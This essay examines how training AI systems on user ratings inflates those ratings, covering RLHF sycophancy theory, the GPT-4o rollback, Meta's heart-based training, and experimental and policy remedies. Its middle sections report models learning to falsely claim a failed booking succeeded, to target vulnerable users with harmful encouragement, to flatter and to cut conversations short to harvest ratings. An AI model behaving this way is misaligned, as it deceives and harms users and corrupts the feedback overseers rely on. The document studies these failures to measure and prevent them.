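Reinforcement learning resembles repeatedly picking the winning response, often by scores from a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They found that training makes a habit more common exactly when, among the responses the model already gives, the habit is positively correlated with a weight that grows exponentially with the reward.

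The simplest case has just two kinds of response. Suppose that all flattering responses earn one reward and all plain ones earn a lower reward, and let Δ be the difference. Then

new odds of flattery = old odds × *e*^(*β*Δ),

where *β* is how hard the training pushes. If the model flatters in 20 per cent of its responses, the odds are 0.25. With *β*Δ = 1 they rise to 0.68, which is a share of about 40 per cent. With *β*Δ = 2 the share reaches 65 per cent. A model that never flattered would not start, because in this idealised process training only changes how often the model gives responses it already gives.

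When rewards vary among responses of the same kind, the result of training depends more on the highest scores the more strongly it pushes for reward. Shapira and colleagues show that a habit can spread even if it usually lowers the reward, provided it occasionally earns an extremely high one.

They also measured how often reward models score agreement higher than correction. They used factual questions in which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

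In this experiment, reward models favoured correction on most questions, and more optimisation made the answers to those questions more honest. But the reward models were not built from the thumbs ratings of an assistant's users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that feedback favours agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. Users who press a thumbs button are always rating answers to their own prompts. If the conjecture is right, their ratings are a riskier basis for training than the judgements of paid raters who did not write the prompts, even when users are not rating out of politeness.

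### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a company training on thumbs ratings and then reversing it. The update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data with other changes, including better use of the model's memory of earlier chats and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the problem.

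OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

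The A/B test was a weak safeguard because thumbs ratings were among the things it measured. If training on thumbs-up makes a model more agreeable, and agreeable answers earn more thumbs-up, the model will do well on a test that counts thumbs-up. The testers' unease was useful because it did not come from users' ratings.

This is good evidence that a major developer found that users' feedback tended to favour agreeable answers. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed, since OpenAI published no figures and did not report retraining the model without that reward. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

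The episode is not evidence of politeness towards the asker. The assistant doesn't ask users to press the thumbs buttons, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they did so to spare its feelings. Users who like being agreed with will give agreeable answers a thumbs-up out of sincere preference, which people in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues seemed to have. To show that politeness affects a model's training, a company would have to compare ratings given to the assistant with ratings of the same chats given elsewhere, and then train a model on each set.

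### Simulated users, then real ones

Researchers had demonstrated a more extreme version of the problem the year before. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-style feedback from simulated users, whom other language models played. They used four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
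|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that the user enjoyed at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In the booking example, the user sincerely gives a good rating, with no flattery involved, because they can't see that the tool failed and believe the trip is booked. Ana makes the same mistake when she rates her letter before noticing the missing notice period, but in the booking example, training has taught the model to cause it.

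In the therapy-like conversations, Williams and colleagues also made only a few of the simulated users willing to reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would barely show this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either, as the trained model scored about the same as the original.

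The researchers' remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip.

These results depend on how the simulated users gave feedback, which the researchers decided in advance. They call their setup for advice on risky choices unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users do so. The main model was small even for 2024, although larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

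Their comparison with paid raters matters more for today's assistants. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A conversation gives it a good deal of information about the user, so it can learn what works on each kind of person. This is another way control over the conversation could make versions differ more in how inflated their ratings are.

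Meta tried something similar with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, or "Love", which they did for only about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. The researchers then trained two new versions using predicted hearts alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a small weight on hearts in one version and a larger weight in the other.

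| | Small weight on hearts | Larger weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" (0.72% without the heart reward) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase in hearts comes from a randomised test with at least a million prompts for each version. The 95 per cent interval for the increase is about 1 to 19 per cent with the small weight and 19 to 37 per cent with the larger one. These intervals should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many. The fall in helpfulness is a prediction from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so it doesn't prove that users got worse help.

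The word "bye" shows how training inflated the ratings. Users often leave a heart to close a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Without being told to, the trained versions learned to create a good moment for a rating by ending conversations, sometimes before the user had finished. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Han and colleagues also found that hearts and helpfulness were generally correlated, yet training harder for hearts lowered the helpfulness score. They suggest that the heart reward diverted training effort from the other goals. A company that had checked only the correlation would have thought hearts were a safe target. Hearts were somewhat informative, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. But people can return to a chatbot because it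 charms them, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### High ratings for conversations that may do harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how real users rate potentially harmful conversations, in this case with Claude. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Examples include confirming a user's theory that relatives are spying on them, declaring a partner toxic, and writing every message in a courtship. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for false beliefs, occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations.

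The researchers then had a language model classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with Claude's thumbs buttons between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was similar across topics, so it doesn't seem to come from users rating personal conversations more generously than, say, programming sessions.

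The share of thumbs-up was well below average when conversations contained signs that users had already been harmed by acting against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written. This is partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. This is consistent with opinion change, since people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

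The study can't show that the harmful features caused the high ratings, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic adds that users who give feedback may not be typical, and that they probably rate mostly chats they found very good or very bad. The study also doesn't measure politeness, since users pressed a button instead of telling the assistant their rating.

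Whether such ratings affect the assistant depends on how the company uses them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each. They then picked the best answer using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more answers did not much change how often the chosen one was disempowering, so this reward model did not reproduce the preference seen in the thumbs data, but it did not correct the problem either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

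### "Do you feel better after this chat?"

A company that wants its assistant to be good for people might ask them "Do you feel better after this chat?" and train on the answers. This seems a healthier target than a star rating, but the answers can still easily be inflated. Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her sister and talks to the assistant about it. She may say yes because the advice will help her make peace. But she may also say yes because the assistant took her side, ended on a cheerful note, or asked just after she had laughed, or because it feels unkind to say no to something that has tried to comfort her.

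Most of these reasons would be legitimate if the company cared only about how Ana feels at that moment. But if it wants the chat to improve her life, relief that is gone by the evening counts as inflation. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. If versions of an assistant hardly differ in their lasting benefit but differ a lot in how good they make people feel for ten minutes, choosing by this question will mostly favour versions that produce the brief good feeling. If σ_Q is 0.05 and σ_I is 0.15 on a five-point scale, the highest-rated of 100 versions would score 0.40 points above average, and 0.36 of those points would be inflation.

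## Measuring the inflation and reducing it

Testing whether control over the conversation worsens the inflation requires an experiment that varies who asks for the rating independently of whether the assistant conducts the chat in anticipation of one.

### Two random choices

Suppose thousands of users ask for a cancellation letter like Ana's. Before each chat, the company's software chooses at random whether to tell the assistant that the user will rate its help afterwards and that it should earn a high score. An assistant told this may praise the user or end with a cheerful summary. A model whose training rewarded good ratings may do the same without being told, in which case the experiment will understate the difference between the two groups of chats.

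When the chat ends, the software makes a second random choice, which determines how the rating is collected. The same assistant asks for it, a different assistant asks, a plain form appears, or an independent research firm emails a form a week later. The question and scale are the same in all four cases. Because this choice happens after the chat, the four groups have had equally good conversations on average, and nobody can have left early because of who was going to ask.

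Comparing the same assistant with a different one shows how reluctant users are to criticise an assistant directly. Comparing the different assistant with the form shows the effect of being asked in conversation. The difference between the form and the research firm combines the effects of wanting to please the company and of a week's delay. A fifth group, given the company's own form after a week, would separate these two effects.

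Two askers are enough for the main question. With invented averages out of 5, the results might be:

| | Plain form | Same assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating not in view | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Rating in view | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

When the assistant ignores ratings, asking for one itself adds 0.1 points. When it tries to earn a good rating, asking for it adds 0.3. The growth is the difference between these differences:

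growth = (4.0 − 3.7) − (3.6 − 3.5) = 0.2 points.

Statisticians call this an interaction. The rise from 3.5 to 4.0 consists of 0.1 points from the asker, 0.2 from the altered conversation and 0.2 from the combination. The interaction could also be negative, for instance if users who notice the flattery resent the assistant asking for a rating. Ratings close to 5 have little room to rise, which would hide some of a positive interaction. The company would need a third random choice to learn what happens when the assistant also words the question.

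### Four times as many people

The growth is much harder to measure than the average effect of the asker. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives the difference from the standard errors. Suppose *N* people divide evenly among the four cells of the table, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect of the asker compares one half of the people with the other half, so its standard error is

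√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

The growth combines four averages, each from a quarter of the people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

The standard error for growth is twice as large as the one for the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so detecting growth takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. By the earlier formula, an experiment needs about 780 people to reliably detect an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 3,140 to detect growth of that size. With all four askers, it would need about 6,270.

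The growth may well be smaller than the effect it modifies. If it is half as large, detecting it takes 16 times as many people. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect has only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting growth half that size, and the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* includes a worked table with the same pattern, in which an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations needs 664 people and one of 0.15 needs 10,624.

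The statistics blog Data Colada also arrives at a factor of four, but from a different starting point. If a study of two groups needs 100 people, a follow-up that tests whether some condition makes the effect disappear needs at least 400. For an assistant, such a follow-up would test whether users are polite only if the assistant was trying to earn a good rating. Adding the two extra groups while keeping each group the same size cuts the chance of detecting such a difference from 80 to 51 per cent.

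An interaction must be twice as large as an average effect to be equally easy to detect when the analysis uses "effect coding", which labels the two conditions of each factor −1 and +1. Coefficients of equal size have equal power, but in this coding the coefficient for an average effect is half the effect, while the coefficient for an interaction is a quarter of the interaction. Two coefficients of 0.1 therefore stand for an average effect of 0.2 and an interaction of 0.4. Some researchers believe that effect coding makes interactions as easy to detect as average effects, which *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) calls a statistical myth that grew out of the true statement about equal coefficients.

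*Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* recommends that medical researchers decide beforehand whether a trial is meant to test several treatments efficiently or to learn how they combine, because a single trial generally can't do both well. The same advice may apply to a company testing several remedies for inflated ratings.

These figures are numbers of answers, so if one user in ten responds, collecting 3,140 answers takes more than 31,000 chats. Few university laboratories could run that many, but a company with millions of users could.

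### Separating opinion from report

Who asks for the rating is chosen at random, and only after the chat, so users in the two columns of the table hold the same opinions on average when the request arrives. If everyone answers, any difference between the columns is report distortion. The 0.2-point difference between the two rows of the form column has a different explanation. The assistant may have charmed users into a better opinion, or it may have written better letters because it was trying harder.

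Experts can settle this by scoring the letters without knowing which instructions the assistant had. They should see only the letter, because praise in the transcript could sway them too. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable replies even when the dispute was somebody else's. If the chat produced only advice, the experts have to read the transcript, preferably without the compliments and the closing summary. Several experts should score each item, since the human judges in the study by Morabito and colleagues agreed poorly with each other. Disagreement among the experts makes the comparison less precise, but it doesn't favour either version as long as they can't tell the versions apart.

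The form may also collect distorted ratings if users want to please the company. A choice involving real money is a useful check. Suppose the company gives Ana $10 and asks for the most she would pay to have the assistant write another letter. A computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she pays it and gets the letter. Otherwise, she keeps the full $10. Her best strategy is to answer truthfully, because too high a figure risks paying more than the letter is worth to her, and too low a figure risks missing a bargain. If the assistant's request raises its star rating but not the amount users would pay, they were probably being kind. Flattery that raises both has probably changed their opinion.

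Winichakul and colleagues used this mechanism with students, who named prices for a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $10. Their average price was $1.87 across all groups and $1.74 among students told that a lower figure would do the researchers a favour. That is a small shift for such a blunt request, but the cost of misreporting may not be the reason, because de Quidt and colleagues found similar responses to demand in three tasks whether the money was real or imaginary. Prices also depend on how much money users have and whether they need another letter, so they are a noisy measure of opinion.

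### Users who don't answer

To handle selection, the company should request ratings from a random sample of all chats, including abandoned ones, and record everyone who declines. Suppose it asks 1,000 users and 400 answer, of whom 320, or 80 per cent, are satisfied. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32 per cent, if the 600 who didn't answer are all dissatisfied, to 92 per cent, if they are all satisfied.

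A second round can narrow this range. The company picks 100 of the silent users at random and pays them to respond. If all 100 do so and 60 are satisfied, the best estimate for the whole sample is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%.

Paying a small random group is much cheaper than paying everyone, and Airbnb's coupon showed that payment can bring in people who had worse experiences. The payment should come from the company and not look like a gift from the assistant.

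Refusals can also bias the experiment. If 40 per cent of users answer the assistant but only 15 per cent fill in the form, the gap between the two sets of ratings reflects both distorted answers and differences in who responded. The company would have to follow up with non-respondents in every group. It also can't ask people whose employers have switched off ratings. Employers can do this on Anthropic's developer site too, according to *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console*.

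### Asking somewhere else, or later

The simplest remedy is to collect the score through a fixed prompt in the interface instead of having the assistant ask for it. The benefit is uncertain, since the best comparisons between similar machines found no clear difference. But the prompt takes very little work to add, so even weak evidence justifies it.

With a form, however, the company can't ask Ana what she had to look up, and people give an AI interviewer more reasons than they do when answering a fixed question. The company can keep most of the interviewer's advantage by having the interface collect and store the score first. The assistant can then ask what went wrong but can't change the score.

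Anonymity has better support, though the evidence comes from people rating people. In the labour market studied by Filippas and colleagues, employers rated workers much more frankly when the workers couldn't see the ratings. But anonymity works only if users believe their ratings are anonymous. Key Discussions gives a first-hand account of opting out of helping to train Anthropic's models and becoming suspicious when Claude Code's survey appeared anyway. Anonymity also prevents the company from finding the conversation behind a complaint. Asking for the transcript separately, as Claude Code does, is a reasonable compromise, although users who agree to share may differ from those who refuse.

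Delaying the rating lets users try the help before they judge it and gives a good mood time to wear off. Its effect on frankness is uncertain. Women's later accounts of their care were far more critical in Dar es Salaam but almost unchanged in Nairobi and Lusaka. A delay also doesn't undo a lasting change of opinion.

The delayed form also has drawbacks. Fewer people answer an email than a question on the screen, and those who do may have forgotten the details. A week later, Ana may remember that the gym accepted her letter but not that she had to find the notice period herself. An in-chat question would reveal that fault, while the delayed form would reveal a letter that looked fine and then failed. A company that wants both kinds of information can randomly choose which users to ask right away and which to ask later.

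### Asking a different question

Telling users that criticism is welcome is easy, but it should work better against demand characteristics than against politeness, because giving a low rating still feels awkward. None of the experiments with machines tested it. If it works too well, some users will look for faults to be helpful, and the average rating will be too low. It is probably more useful for collecting complaints than for measuring satisfaction.

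Another approach is to show the user two answers and ask which is better. If both come from the same assistant, the user can't offend it by preferring one and has no reason to lean towards either. The comparison must not reveal which answer the company hopes will win, since people in Bangalore favoured the interviewer's device even when the two devices were identical.

Asking users to compare two answers removes the pressure to be polite, but it doesn't remove the appeal of flattery, because a user may sincerely prefer the answer that agrees with them. Users also have to read twice as much, and the company learns which answer the user prefers but not whether either is good.

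### Hiding each person's answer

Survey researchers have two techniques for questions that people are reluctant to answer truthfully. Both hide what any one person thinks but let the researcher estimate the share of the group that holds an opinion.

In a list experiment, half the users see four harmless statements, such as "I used the assistant on a phone" and "I needed the answer today". The other half see the same four and a fifth, "The help was not good enough to use." All users report how many statements are true, but not which. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent of users agree with the fifth statement.

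In the simplest form of randomised response, each user secretly tosses a coin. After heads, they answer "yes" whatever they think. After tails, they answer truthfully whether the help was too poor to use. If π is the true share of dissatisfied users, the expected share of "yes" answers is

λ = ½ + ½π, so π = 2λ − 1.

If 65 per cent say yes, the estimate is again 30 per cent. A "yes" insults nobody, because the coin may have required it.

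Both methods add random noise, which the company has to overcome with more answers. With 30 per cent of users dissatisfied, the numbers needed for a standard error of 2 percentage points are:

| Method | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 525 |
| Randomised response with a coin | 2,275 |
| List experiment with four harmless statements | about 11,050 |

The last row assumes that each harmless statement is independently true for half the users. A large company could collect that many answers, but the main obstacle is getting users to follow the procedure. They may count the statements carelessly, find a coin toss absurd after asking the assistant for a letter, or refuse to say "yes" when they were satisfied. If even a few satisfied users ignore the coin, the estimate of dissatisfaction falls, which is the error the method was meant to prevent. Indirect questioning therefore makes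 more sense in an occasional study than in a product, and it can't detect opinion change.

### Pushing ratings both ways

Opposed demand treatments (requests for high or low answers) can put bounds around an average rating and also test whether a comparison between two versions is robust. Suppose a new version of the assistant leads by 0.3 points. The company asks some of the new version's users for low ratings and some of the old version's users for high ones. If the new version still leads among these users, cues weaker than those requests can't explain its advantage.

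Winichakul and colleagues ran this kind of worst-case test on well-known findings in economics. One is that people pay too much for long shots and too little for near-certain wins. To try to erase this pattern, the researchers asked one group for low prices on a long shot and another for high prices on a near-certain win. The first group still paid an average of $1.74 for a ticket worth $1, and the second offered only $6.11 for a ticket worth $9. The other directional findings they tested also held, among students and in both online samples.

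If asking users for a particular rating barely changes the ratings they give, that is good evidence against demand effects, though not against politeness or flattery. A large change proves little, because the requests may have been much stronger than anything on the normal rating screen. The test should be run in a small study that participants have agreed to join, because a user of a real product who reads "You will do us a favour if you give a low rating" may reasonably stop taking the company's surveys seriously.

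### Rules about asking for ratings

App stores have restricted how software may ask for public reviews. Amazon's *Policy Requirements for Alexa Skills*, last updated in May 2024, lets a skill (an add-on for the voice assistant Alexa) invite users to rate it but not explicitly request a positive rating. It also forbids paying for reviews. Amazon's newer *Policy Requirements* for Alexa add-ons, from July 2026, don't mention positive ratings, but they reject add-ons whose main purpose is surveying customers.

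Google addresses selection by forbidding Android apps to ask users anything before or while they show the rating card, including "Do you like the app?" Without this rule, an app could send everyone who says yes to the public rating and everyone else to a private complaint form. Google also advises developers to wait until a user has enough experience of the app to give useful feedback, and its *User Ratings, Reviews, and Installs* prohibits incentives and forced pop-ups.

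Google designed the card to need no extra prompting because it wanted "honest and unbiased" feedback, according to the Android Developers Blog (2020). The same post quotes a developer whose five-star ratings had quadrupled since adopting the card, but this may only mean that more people left ratings of every kind. Google also picked the testimonial, so it is weak evidence about whether the card reduces bias.

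These rules govern public reviews and third-party software, but not ratings that a developer collects in its own assistant's chat. The closest equivalents for those ratings are developers' instructions to their models. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions for one Claude model. They don't bar Claude from mentioning ratings, and they allow it to point out the thumbs-down button if a user seems unhappy. An earlier version in Anthropic's *System prompts* was firmer and stated that Claude "informs" such users about the button.

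The instructions contain no matching line about thumbs-up for happy users, so they probably push the ratings down. That is safer than inflation, but it could still distort a comparison between versions, because a version that is better at noticing unhappy users would send more of them to the thumbs-down button and get lower ratings. The current instructions also tell Claude not to "try to elicit another turn" from someone who is ready to leave, which seems to rule out asking for a rating after a goodbye.

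Outsiders can't be sure that these are the only instructions on the subject. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, and that Claude's chat apps receive further unpublished instructions depending on which features are on.

OpenAI makes a more general commitment in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Fishing for good ratings would arguably break the spirit of that commitment. But a written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic.

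A ban on mentioning ratings has the same weakness. It would stop an assistant from asking for five stars, and a company could check compliance by searching transcripts, but training could still reward whatever earns a good rating. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye more often without having to mention hearts. The ban therefore works best if the company also keeps chat ratings out of training and lets software outside the assistant's control decide whom to ask and when. Even then, some dissatisfied users wouldn't find out that they can complain, because the assistant could no longer tell them about the button.
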